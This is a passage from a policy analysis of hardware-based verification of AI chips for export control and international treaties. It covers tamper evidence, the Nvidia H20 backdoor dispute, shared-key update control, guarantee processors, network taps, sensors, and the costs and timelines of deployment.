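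O'Gara and colleagues recommend mathematical proofs for the most critical components, several layers of protection, and regular audits modelled on FIPS, the US government's standards for information security. Audits would help, but Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security component despite its high certification.

A protective enclosure around the chip or server puts most of the physical defences in one place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers an enclosure easier to harden than thousands of small circuits, although one successful attack on it could defeat the whole mechanism. Makers could develop enclosures without redesigning the AI chip. CNAS suggests giving some of the development work to academic and commercial security laboratories.

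Random inspections can make up for imperfect protection. If a state altered 80 chips out of 10,000, inspecting about 370 at random would have roughly a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The inspector would still have to recognise the signs of tampering. Tamper-evident cameras could watch the chips between visits. Tampering on any scale also involves people who might report it, although a state could keep the group small.

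These measures need only make detection likely enough to deter cheating. Suppose that cheating brings a state a gain *G* if it succeeds and a loss *L* if inspectors find out, and that the chance of detection is *p*. A state that simply weighs the two will comply if:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

If a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, any chance of detection above 50 per cent is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to exceed 90 per cent. A state that expected a secret AI programme to give it a decisive military advantage might put the gain higher still, and then even a very good inspection system would not deter it. Deterrence therefore depends on the size of the penalties as well as on how reliably the chips reveal cheating.

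### Smuggling and treaties need different defences

Tamper evidence is of little use against smugglers, because no inspector will visit the chip's final destination. Inspections before that point can also fail. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* describes a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, installed 2,400 AI chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The chips would have passed an examination for tampering, since nobody had needed to tamper with them.

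For export control, measures such as a hardened licence check, compulsory updates and an enclosure that disables the chip if tampered with are more useful, because they keep working after the chip goes missing. They don't have to be perfect. If defeating the protection on a $30,000 chip cost $20,000 in labour and ruined chips, smuggling would be much less profitable. A flaw that worked on every chip would be a much bigger problem, because one group could find it and sell the method to others. Buyers in China might also get help from the state, and the mechanism would then have to withstand attacks by state laboratories even if the smuggler was an ordinary criminal.

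CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department trust the mechanisms in stages, granting export licences for different places according to the chip's security features. A mechanism might be adequate for a cloud company in a friendly country long before it was adequate for China. Staging seems sensible because an early failure would do less damage, and designers could learn from it what to strengthen.

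A state that has signed a treaty with a rival has far greater resources than a smuggler, but it has agreed to inspections and wants to appear compliant. Tamper-evident chips and random inspections suit this situation well, especially if the treaty makes tampering itself a violation. Inspectors would then not have to prove what the altered chip had computed.

Public prizes for finding flaws would be less reassuring for verifying a treaty than for export control, because an intelligence agency that found a flaw in its rival's verification chips, or in the ones it meant to cheat with, would probably keep it secret. Each side would therefore want its own experts to test the design before signing, and would want the treaty to provide for further tests and repairs.

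For chips now on sale, premise 3 is probably false if the owner is a state. It could become true for covert cheating if makers added tamper evidence and states accepted enough inspections. It would remain doubtful for a state that openly left the treaty. That state could expel the inspectors and would no longer need to hide damage to its chips. Only tamper-proofing would then protect the mechanism, and the state would have the laboratories and time to defeat it.

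## Whether owners and rival states can accept the mechanism

Premise 5 is that all parties can accept having the mechanism in their chips. If they refused, even a mechanism that resisted every attack would be useless. The owners of the chips have the most reason to object. They may worry that the chip contains a hidden function, that it will leak their secrets, that its maker or a government could switch it off, or that a system installed for a narrow purpose will gradually monitor more. Each worry needs its own remedy, though public argument tends to treat them all as a question of "backdoors", meaning hidden ways into a system.

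### Nvidia and the H20

All four worries came up in a dispute over the H20, a less advanced AI chip that Nvidia sold in China. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the chip and submit supporting documents. In its notice, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. It also said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned of backdoors in foreign chips and recommended domestic ones for sensitive posts.

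The notice contained no technical evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. It was mainly about what Nvidia could do and what Washington might order it to do. Buyers still have fair reason to worry about this, because only Nvidia can sign the firmware on its control processors.

Nvidia denied the allegation the same day, and in August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a longer statement by its chief security officer, David Reber. The statement argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could disable the chips. It cites the Clipper encryption chip, whose government back door had security flaws and undermined users' confidence. Reber accepts optional software that the customer controls, but he compares a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking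 brake.

This is a good argument against an off-switch that is secret or that a single party controls. It is much weaker against attestation or a timed location check, neither of which lets anyone stop the chip. TRT World reports that security specialists think location checks need not compromise a chip's integrity or its customers' confidentiality. That seems right for the timed check, which gives the server no access to the owner's model or data and no control over the chip.

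Nvidia's denial is also very hard to verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a party can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but has no equally simple way to prove that it lacks one. Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence partly with such suspicions in mind. Its agent is read-only and open-source. Nvidia says the software cannot change a GPU's configuration, and customers can save a sample of its output to see what it collects. TechSpot points out that Nvidia might use the software to discover a chip in a forbidden region but could not use it to disable the chip. The open code is good evidence about the agent, but not about the firmware and circuits underneath, which the Chinese regulator had asked about.

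The dispute soon affected the market. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August, Chinese authorities had urged a range of companies to avoid the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* links China's reluctance to buy the chip to Beijing's wariness of American control over its GPU supply, and describes a shift towards domestic chips such as Huawei's. Later in 2025, when President Trump said he would allow sales of the more capable H200, analysts doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy it.

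China also wants a chip industry of its own, so it might have steered buyers towards Huawei anyway. But American proposals for tracking gave it a public reason to do so before any law required a mechanism. For export control, a shift to Huawei means lost sales and less American influence over the chips China uses. For a treaty, it would mean that Huawei's chips needed mechanisms too, and the United States would then ask whether those chips had backdoors.

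### Looking for a hidden function

If the maker publishes a chip's design, outsiders can search it for backdoors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point to existing open projects such as OpenTitan, a design for a root of trust, and seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests putting the verification functions in a dedicated block, which a maker such as Nvidia could open to auditors while keeping the rest of the chip secret.

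Reviewers may still miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two public encryption standards. They recommend that designers justify each choice to experts from rival states, so that a choice with no good technical reason would attract attention. The factory may not follow even a sound design, so somebody also has to examine the finished chips.

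A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them without destroying the chip. A laboratory could photograph one layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off and repeat, but the researchers are unsure whether this would work for a whole chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so the chip examined in the laboratory may differ from the ones in the data centre.

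Random sampling reduces this problem. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors thoroughly test about one finished device in 1,000 and image at least some of these in detail. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample would include at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent

If the attacker had altered only 100, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. Sampling three devices in 1,000 would raise the first figure to 95 per cent. In a shipment of a million chips at $30,000 each, inspectors would then destroy up to 3,000 chips worth $90 million, or 0.3 per cent of the shipment's value. States could afford that for an important treaty, though the laboratory work would cost extra. The analysts would also still have to recognise the alteration.

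Sampling works best against an attack that needs many altered chips, such as a plan to disable a country's data centres. It works poorly against espionage, where Harack and colleagues warn that a single altered chip could be enough if it gave the attacker access to the unencrypted data of a whole group of linked chips.

If the designer had put a backdoor in every chip, any sample would contain it, but to find it analysts would have to compare images of the chip with the full design files. Researchers have yet to develop a reliable way to do this. Chip designers and manufacturers also guard those files as trade secrets, and their governments would probably regard disclosure as a threat to national security.

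Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, inspectors could also watch the manufacture of the guarantee processor, the proposed secure processor beside each AI chip. Each bloc would keep a representative in the factory, and some machines would be unable to make a different design without authorisation. The factory would distribute chips at random to testing laboratories and customers, so an attacker could not direct an altered batch to a chosen victim. A factory that made only a simple security chip might agree to this, but TSMC would find it much harder to admit Chinese and American inspectors to its most advanced production lines.

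### Keeping secrets while answering questions

A mechanism with no hidden functions can still reveal too much through its official reports. Fleet Intelligence doesn't collect the owner's models or training data, but its readings resemble those that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used to recognise training. If the agent sends readings often enough, an owner who shares them might reveal to Nvidia when it is training a model.

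Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist any system that reveals where all their chips are, since an enemy could attack those sites. This is a bigger obstacle for a treaty than for export control, which needs only a rough location. Harack and colleagues suggest researching sealed, containerised data centres that a state could move to undisclosed places while the verifier kept monitoring the equipment inside. Nobody has yet shown that such data centres would satisfy both sides.

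*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping all communication under the owner's control. The guarantee processor would never contact a regulator without the owner's permission, and the owner could review each message before it was sent. The owner could also compile firmware updates from published source code and carry them into a data centre with no internet connection. These measures would make it much harder for a hidden function to send data out or receive a command, but they would not stop a hidden function that acted on a timer.

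For tests of a model, the processor could release only "pass" or "fail", which carries at most one bit of information. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 6.4 trillion bits, so even a million tests would reveal far too little to steal the model.

A single bit can still reveal a valuable secret if the verifier chooses the question. A test meant to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might instead measure whether it knew about a new radar system. The developer could rule this out by reading the test, but could then train the model to pass it. Harack and colleagues propose "meta-evaluations", which would check that a secret test measures what its author claims, but concede that these may never be perfect. A bare "fail" is also a poor basis for accusing a state of breaking a treaty. The accused state would want to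 know what the model had done wrong, and the verifier might have to reveal the test to explain.

### Who can change the rules

The third worry is that somebody could disable the chips by withholding a licence or installing a restrictive update. Petrie and colleagues propose that the guarantee processor reject any update without signatures from *k* of *n* authorised parties, rather than leaving approval to the maker.

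Suppose there are five key-holders (the United States, China, the European Union, India and a group of smaller states) and a change needs three signatures. No holder can change the rules alone, and neither can any two. Any three can, whatever the others think. Blocking a change also takes three, because if only two refuse, the other three can still sign. In general, blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.)

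| Signatures required, out of five | Who can approve a change | Refusals needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any holder alone | 5 |
| 2 | Any two | 4 |
| 3 | Any three | 3 |
| 4 | Any four | 2 |
| 5 | All five together | 1 |

With a threshold of three, a thief would need to steal three keys to install a false update, and the system could lose two keys and keep working. But China could not stop the United States, the European Union and India from approving a rule that slowed the chips Chinese companies mostly used. The United States would face the same danger from a different group of three. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major powers to insist on a veto, which would mean requiring all five signatures, or at least those of both rivals.

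A veto creates a different danger if the rules expire. Aarne and Petrie would have each update expire after a set period, for example three months, so that every chip had to install the latest version. With a threshold of three, if three holders refused to sign any update, the current version would expire and all the chips would lock. If each holder had a veto, one refusal would be enough. The refusing state would normally lock its own chips too, but if it had secretly found a way to bypass the mechanism, it could shut down everyone else's chips and keep using its own.

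One remedy is to require fewer signatures to extend the existing rules than to change them. If an extension needed only one signature, the chips would lock only if all five holders refused. But a state that held a key could publicly agree to a stricter rule, secretly sign an extension of the old one, and use it in some of its own data centres. Attestation would expose the old version on any chip that reported, but the state could claim to have lost the chips that didn't. Requiring two signatures for an extension would make this harder, because the state would need an accomplice, and the chips would still lock only if at least four holders refused. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

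The same reasoning applies to operating licences. If a licence from any one of the five holders were valid, no rival could disable China's chips, because China, as one of the holders, could license them itself. But it could also keep licensing them after breaking the agreement, just as it could if each state issued its own licences.

Requiring multiple signatures protects only against changes made through the official update process, not against a backdoor built into the circuits. The maker also installs the key-holders' public keys when it assembles the device, and a dishonest maker might add a sixth key of its own. Shared control of the rules therefore depends on being able to check the hardware.

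### How the scope could widen

The terms of monitoring can change quickly even if the software stays the same. Within about a year, Nvidia turned Fleet Intelligence from an optional service into a requirement for some foreign cloud companies, and Representative Foster already plans to follow the location bill with one on licences. According to a report reposted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the location bill left room for later measures, including remote kill switches.

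Baker and colleagues would limit verification to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months, so a university with 50 GPUs would be exempt. This exemption is probably the simplest protection for ordinary users, but it doesn't suit every rule. A verifier that ignored smaller clusters would miss violations of the draft treaty's limit, which about 80 H100s could reach in a year. The exemption makes more sense with a limit of 10^25 FLOP, because reaching it would take 3,000 H100s about 96 days.

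The limit would also become less effective as developers learned to do more with less computing power or to train across many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that training across sites will work well, and conclude that the rules would have to cover small data centres too. They suggest testing a random sample of small workloads, which would be less intrusive than testing all of them but would still bring many more owners into the system.

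As another safeguard, Petrie and colleagues propose that every chip should always be able to return to a basic set of rules, such as a cap on cluster size. A company or state that objected to a new restriction could then refuse the update and keep working on a small scale. Aarne and Petrie think this fallback would be very hard to build into early versions. They also think major states would not accept an indefinite ban on their most advanced research if they refused an update.

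A stronger guarantee would limit how the chip's rules could change in future. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the original vision of David Dalrymple, a researcher at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The chip would enforce an agreed set of rules by itself, without reporting to any authority, and those rules would prevent later updates from weakening its privacy and security protections. The paper concludes that important parts of this vision are probably infeasible at first, both technically and politically. It is hard to write a program that can recognise an abusive rule in advance.

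A simpler version would let the rules become looser but never stricter. Owners would know from the start the strictest rules they could face, but regulators could not respond to a new danger or force anyone to repair a security flaw. That would remove much of the benefit of putting the rules in updatable firmware. But owners have trouble believing promises about the mechanism's scope because it can be reprogrammed.

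Sharing keys does not protect chip users who hold none. A government that could check or restrict every powerful chip in its territory would gain power over the companies and researchers who used them. Petrie and colleagues reply that a determined government could get similar control by allowing only licensed cloud companies to buy AI chips and ordering them to monitor their customers. This is true, but a mechanism already in every chip would make such control cheaper and quicker to introduce. Petrie and colleagues recommend legal and perhaps constitutional limits, and would put the mechanism only in data-centre chips, not personal devices.

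Aarne and Petrie think that agreements that only verify conduct are less open to abuse than ones that enforce rules, because the chip's user can always refuse to answer. However, Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat a failure to cooperate as a violation, or as a sign of one.

### Can a rival's chip ever be acceptable?

The main argument that rival states cannot accept the mechanism is that they cannot fully inspect each other's chips. Chinese experts cannot examine an advanced American chip without destroying it, cannot prove that another chip is identical, and are unlikely to get the full design. American experts would have the same trouble with a Huawei chip, and would also worry that its attestations were false. Aarne and Petrie also expect existing commercial security designs to be inadequate, since companies made them for lower stakes.

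The two sides could perhaps accept the mechanism because they might need to agree on only a small part of the machine. Aarne and Petrie think experts could check the logic of a security processor after the fact, and that rivals could jointly design the physical protection, which is harder to verify. If the rivals could not work together on that, each could supply its own security processor, and the device would run only when the two processors' outputs matched. A backdoor in one would then be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Using two processors might raise the cost of security from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the total.

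This design protects against forged reports and secret commands better than against off-switches. If the device locks whenever the two processors' outputs differ, either side could disable it by building a fault into its own processor. Both sides would also have to trust the enclosure around the processors and the circuit that compares their outputs.

The scale of chip smuggling suggests that many Chinese buyers wanted American chips despite the risk of a backdoor. Beijing's guidance on these chips was strictest for government and security work. A rival's chip may therefore be acceptable for commercial AI long before it is acceptable for military use. But those buyers chose the chips for their performance and could keep them off the internet, whereas a state under a treaty would have to let the chips report on its activities, and perhaps restrict them, for years.

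On present evidence, neither rival could verify an entire advanced chip designed by the other. A small security component looks easier to verify, especially if it is made with older technology. Harack and colleagues note that laboratories can reliably image simple, single-layer chips with much larger features. Such a chip would be far too slow to train a model, but it might be fast enough to check signatures and count licences. Premise 5 therefore looks most plausible for a mechanism that both sides helped to design, that returns brief answers to agreed questions, and that neither can use to switch off the other's chips, though no AI chip now on sale has such a mechanism.

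## Building verification into the chip or attaching it from outside

A security component that two rivals design together could sit inside the AI chip or be a separate device on a network cable, on a power supply or in a sealed box with the whole machine. Premise 6 is that built-in mechanisms work better than such alternatives, or will be available sooner. Baker and colleagues, in a working paper from RAND, describe six approaches, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. One uses functions built into the AI chips. Two use attached devices: network taps, which copy data passing between chips, and analogue sensors, which measure physical quantities such as current. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies.

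### Devices that watch the chips

A network tap reads the traffic on a link and logs some of it. A tap would reveal the most right beside the AI chip, on its links to memory and to neighbouring chips. Baker and colleagues think this would be very difficult, because those links carry around a terabyte a second, Nvidia keeps the design of its chip-to-chip links secret, and makers put the memory in the same package as the processor. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second and follow more open specifications, so a tap there is easier to build, but it misses traffic that stays inside a server.

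A tap could not store all the data it sees, because a one-terabyte drive would fill in ten seconds on a link between servers and in one second beside the chip. It would therefore log random samples, including some of the kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs. The verifier could re-run a few kernels on trusted chips to confirm that they do what the prover says. It would then have to establish that the logged kernels and data came from the declared program and nothing else, which is an unsolved problem. A tap might also send a cluster enough random data to fill most of the cluster's memory, then request it back. If the cluster returned the data, it would have had little memory left for a secret model.

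Taps conflict with confidential computing, because a copy of encrypted traffic reveals very little. The prover would have to share its keys with analysis chips that it supervises, or leave confidential mode off in normal operation. A treaty that relied on both taps and confidential computing would need rules about when each applied.

The hashing scheme in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* avoids some of these problems because it taps the edge of the data centre, where much less data passes. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. If the prover has misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random requests have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record.

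Neither side has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any electronics, gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the prover can confirm that only hashes leave. The device also overwrites the parts of each message where the prover could hide a signal with random numbers that both sides help generate. It then releases messages on a fixed schedule, so their timing reveals much less.

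Some information would still escape, because a verifier who re-runs a chatbot's answers has to tolerate small rounding differences, and a prover could use them to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produced 2,000 tokens a second, this would add up to 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Stricter control of rounding could prevent most of this leakage. A larger limitation is that the device monitors only what crosses the boundary, so it would miss a forbidden workload whose results stayed inside. Nobody had built the device in hardware by June 2026, but according to the paper, a demonstration should cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

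Analogue sensors are simpler because they never handle the owner's data. The probe Kimpson used to detect hidden training raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A single alarm gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, and the verifier would need a way to decide which to pursue.

The method's weak point is its initial recordings of permitted work. If the verifier forgets to record a permitted activity, false alarms will soon reveal the mistake. When idle time was left out, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97 per cent of it. Secret training during the recording session causes no such alarms, and a small amount is enough to make the monitor miss disguised training later. Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, and the monitor then missed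 all the training in a run that mixed it with inference. It still caught undisguised training, so a verifier who tested it only with undisguised training would have believed that it worked.

Other sensor designs also have gaps. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught only 48 to 88 per cent of one disguised form of training, although a second test, which looks for each update of the model, raised this to at least 98 per cent. A single meter for a whole site would need far less equipment than a probe on every chip, but Kimpson and colleagues warn that the site's power equipment can filter out the rhythm that reveals training.

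Sensors can reveal unexpected work but cannot confirm that a declared workload is genuine. To check that, the verifier would re-run samples of the workload in a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides secure. The verifier supplies and operates the machines so that it can trust the results. The prover guards the room around them, blocks radio signals, checks people as they leave and limits how much information goes out. Re-running is most accurate on the prover's own type of chip, but a verifier may fear that a rival's chip contains a backdoor that falsifies the results. The verifier could instead emulate the chip in software on trusted hardware. One expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs roughly 10,000 times as much, so it would suit only tiny samples.

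A sealed server enclosure is the attached equivalent of a licensed chip. It surrounds a whole server and stops the server from working unless the monitoring devices inside confirm that it is following the rules. Moving the server to a secret site would therefore not make it usable for forbidden work. However, the prover would first have to hand the server over for sealing, so enclosures would not help with servers the prover had already hidden.

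Programmes that rely on people could start sooner than any of these devices. A large AI project tends to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that staff make regular visits of equal length to an office the verifier controls, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. Programmes could also reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission did in 2023 with awards of about $600 million. However, a state might confine a secret project to a small, loyal group, and nobody can say in advance how often this would succeed.

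### The guarantee processor

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, lies between the built-in and attached approaches. Petrie and colleagues propose putting an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second, much simpler chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can read, encrypt or block it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and blows microscopic fuses in the AI chip, permanently disabling it.

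This position would let the device track a model as it moves from chip to chip. For example, the guarantee processor could count the operations in a training run and attach a signed total to the encrypted model before sending it on. The next guarantee processor could check the total and stop the run once the total reached the limit. Petrie and colleagues also list limits on dataset size, proof that a developer did not use certain data, and required safety tests during training as possible uses.

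The guarantee processor is a separate chip, so its designers can keep it simple, publish its design and choose who makes it. Unlike a distant tap, it can also read traffic before encryption and some of the AI chip's internal state. It is still an open question how closely the two chips must be integrated. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers changes to the AI chip's circuits, retrofitted hardware, and changes to firmware or software alone. One version would repurpose the network card that connects a server to its cluster.

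Speed may be a serious problem, because the guarantee processor has to handle all of the AI chip's traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published analysis of the resulting slowdown. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* allows several AI chips to share an enclosure and a guarantee processor. With one guarantee processor per eight-GPU server, 10,000 chips would need 1,250 guarantee processors. Sharing could also keep the fastest links inside the enclosure, where they would not slow down, but the guarantee processor could then monitor less of the data the chips exchange.

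Progress since 2024 has been slow. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described work on a proof of concept made from ordinary parts. It would cost less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor, and would not meet all the security requirements. *Can hardware save us from software*, an undated essay, reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, that an early prototype worked in a demonstration the same month, and that no flexHEG project was active when the essay was written.

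Also in November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Those two years have passed. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed guarantee processors among the designs that need research and development. The estimate may have been reasonable for a well-funded project, but flexHEG does not seem to have become one. Work on some of the parts has continued. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* cites TamperSec, a project on tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips, and Petrie's 2025 proposal for a small component that would monitor traffic between an AI chip and its memory.

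Sources disagree on whether companies would pay for such hardware without a treaty. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, expect demand from AI developers who want to make credible claims about their models' capabilities or safety. *Can hardware save us from software* is more pessimistic, because hardware security needs a lot of funding and often earns little. The funding record so far supports the more pessimistic view, and governments may have to pay for the early work.

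The guarantee processor's software may be easier to secure than its enclosure. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the design, Dalrymple (2025) cites a US military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017 as evidence that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs. The project's methods would suit a guarantee processor with a short program, but they would not protect it from a laboratory that cut into the enclosure.

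### The case for separate hardware

RAND argues for keeping verification hardware separate from the AI chip, partly because performance and security conflict in a chip that must do both jobs. A separate device would not have to compete on speed, so its designers could put security first. The verifier could obtain the device from a supply chain it trusts, and the rivals could agree on one simple, open design. If researchers found a flaw in the device's circuits, the parties could replace the device and keep the AI chip. The prover could also keep these devices off the internet, which would make it hard for the verifier to send a sabotage command to many of them at once.

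Separating the verification mechanism from the chip does not guarantee security, as the record of dedicated security modules shows, but Baker and colleagues think it makes the problems of incentives, suppliers and complexity much less severe.

Harack and colleagues, at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and elsewhere, also favour simple separate devices. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They make pessimistic assumptions, such as that treaties cover even military uses of AI. One of their schemes combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a mutually verified data centre that analyses confidential information.

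This division of labour avoids putting a complicated analysis program into millions of devices. A narrow device could record what passed through it, and the parties could change how they analysed the records without modifying the device. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, similarly suggests that narrow mechanisms might be technically easier and more desirable than flexible ones. But a recorder cannot stop a forbidden training run, and its records may lack information that a future rule requires. FlexHEG's designers accept a more complicated device so that it can block forbidden runs and adapt to new rules.

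The best reply to RAND's argument, made in the same paper, is that only functions built into the AI chip can read its code and data directly, whereas outside devices must infer what it did. This difference matters most when the limit on computation is low. Even in the most favourable power-measurement result above, a prover could hide 5.9 per cent of the machine's maximum output. For a cluster of 10,000 H100s, that share would be about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP a year, nearly twenty times the draft treaty's limit.

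Direct access helps only if the verifier can trust the chip. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds the case for trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas used in confidential computing, compelling, but names the difficulty of auditing the hardware as their biggest problem. An attached device gives a less complete view, but experts from both sides have a better chance of checking the device itself.

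| Option | What it can see | Precision | Use with existing chips | Supply chain and security | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in functions | Code, data and memory | Potentially the highest | Only what firmware can add | Depends on the AI chip's maker | Redesigning and replacing chips |
| Guarantee processor | All traffic to and from the chip, and some internal state | High, if it can keep up | Yes, in retrofitted versions | Separate open design, but needs a strong enclosure | A device for each chip or server, and possible slowdown |
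| Tap between servers | Samples of traffic | Moderate | Yes | Separate devices, but encryption may blind them | Devices, storage and analysis |
| Tap at the site's edge | Hashes of all traffic in and out | High for traffic, none for results kept inside | Yes | Needs no shared trusted processor, but needs a guarded site | Development, data storage and guards |
| Analogue sensors | Type of work and a rough amount | Low for amounts | Yes | Simple, but depends on honest recordings | Up to one sensor per chip |
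| Trusted cluster | Declared work that the verifier re-runs | High for the samples | Yes | Both sides guard it | Chips, buildings and staff |
| Sealed server | Whatever the devices inside report | Same as those devices | Yes, if the owner hands servers over | Depends on the enclosure | Enclosures and installation |

### Delay, replacement and the chips already sold

CNAS estimates that built-in mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and about 4 more years to spread, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. If work began in January 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart estimate a shorter 2 to 5 years, but their estimate covers stronger chip security rather than every function that a treaty might need.

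States could shorten the second stage by replacing chips early. Baker and colleagues give an idea of the cost:

4 million H100s × $30,000 = $120 billion

The 4 million figure is badly out of date as a count of chips in use, because it comes from an estimate of Nvidia's data-centre GPU shipments in 2023 alone. A forecast from that year put H100 shipments at about 500,000 in 2023 and between 1.5 and 2 million in 2024. Epoch AI's figures on smuggling imply that China alone had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. The worldwide stock must now be well above 4 million, and each additional million chips would add $30 billion to the replacement cost at the same price.

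The full price overstates the burden, because owners would eventually replace these chips anyway. If a chip normally lasted five years and a treaty retired it after three, the owner would lose two-fifths of its useful life. For 4 million H100s, that would cost owners about $48 billion. Factory capacity might be a tighter constraint than money. At 2 million chips a year, factories would need two years to make 4 million replacements, even if they made nothing else.

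Attached devices would also require a large production effort, but a cheaper one. With one device for every eight-GPU server, 4 million chips would need 500,000 devices. At an assumed price of $1,000 each, the devices would cost $500 million, less than half a per cent of the cost of new chips. Installation, inspections and trusted clusters would add to that cost.

During these delays, developers will learn to do more with less computing power. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. About 800 H100s can complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a year. After five and a half years, about 18 of these chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time, and after eight years, three could. Even a good built-in mechanism might arrive after the dangerous runs had become too small to monitor. Attached devices would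 arrive earlier, but their larger errors would matter more each year.

New chipmakers could also make a built-in mechanism less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a few companies may dominate production for only about as long as the mechanisms take to develop and spread. A factory outside the agreement could make chips without the mechanism. A state that declared such chips could still put them under taps or sensors, which require no preparation by the chipmaker. If the state hid the chips, neither approach would work without another way to find them.

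Chips sold before the mechanism is introduced would remain a problem even as a small share of the total. If sales doubled every year and nobody retired a chip, about 94 per cent of all chips would have the mechanism four years after its introduction, but the other 6 per cent would still run. If that 6 per cent included 4 million H100s, they could together carry out 50,000 training runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year. Inspectors would have to find and count these older chips, attach devices to them or oversee their destruction.

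### What could start now

Baker and colleagues, including RAND researcher Lennart Heim, argue for cautious enthusiasm about built-in mechanisms. They expect the mechanisms to have unfixable flaws unless there is a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. But they accept that existing features may be secure enough for some purposes, and that better ones could be worth developing while states start with methods that are closer to ready.

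Heim and his co-authors therefore want governments and philanthropists to fund research on both built-in and attached devices, in addition to the pilot projects and outside testing described earlier. They also want states to combine several approaches. If three independent methods each missed 30 per cent of violations, together they would miss only 2.7 per cent. Real methods are rarely that independent. A hidden data centre, for example, might escape the taps, the sensors and the built-in mechanisms. Evidence from whistleblowers would be especially useful because it does not depend on first finding the chips.

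The functions discussed so far differ greatly in how soon they could be ready:

| What is needed | Functions |
|---|---|
| Existing chips, with available or nearly finished software | Firmware attestation on Blackwell chips; confidential tests of models; timed location checks; chip-hours from billing records |
| New firmware | Licence checks; random snapshots of a model's weights; possibly signed readings of a chip's activity |
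| New AI chips | Dedicated operation meters; licence checks in thousands of circuits; compulsory security modules; stronger built-in protection against tampering |
| Attached devices | Taps; analogue sensors; retrofitted guarantee processors; sealed servers |

Complete workload certificates do not fit neatly into the table, because recognising disguised code is still an open problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that the mechanisms treaties need most, such as operation meters and proof of how a developer trained a model, are generally the least mature.

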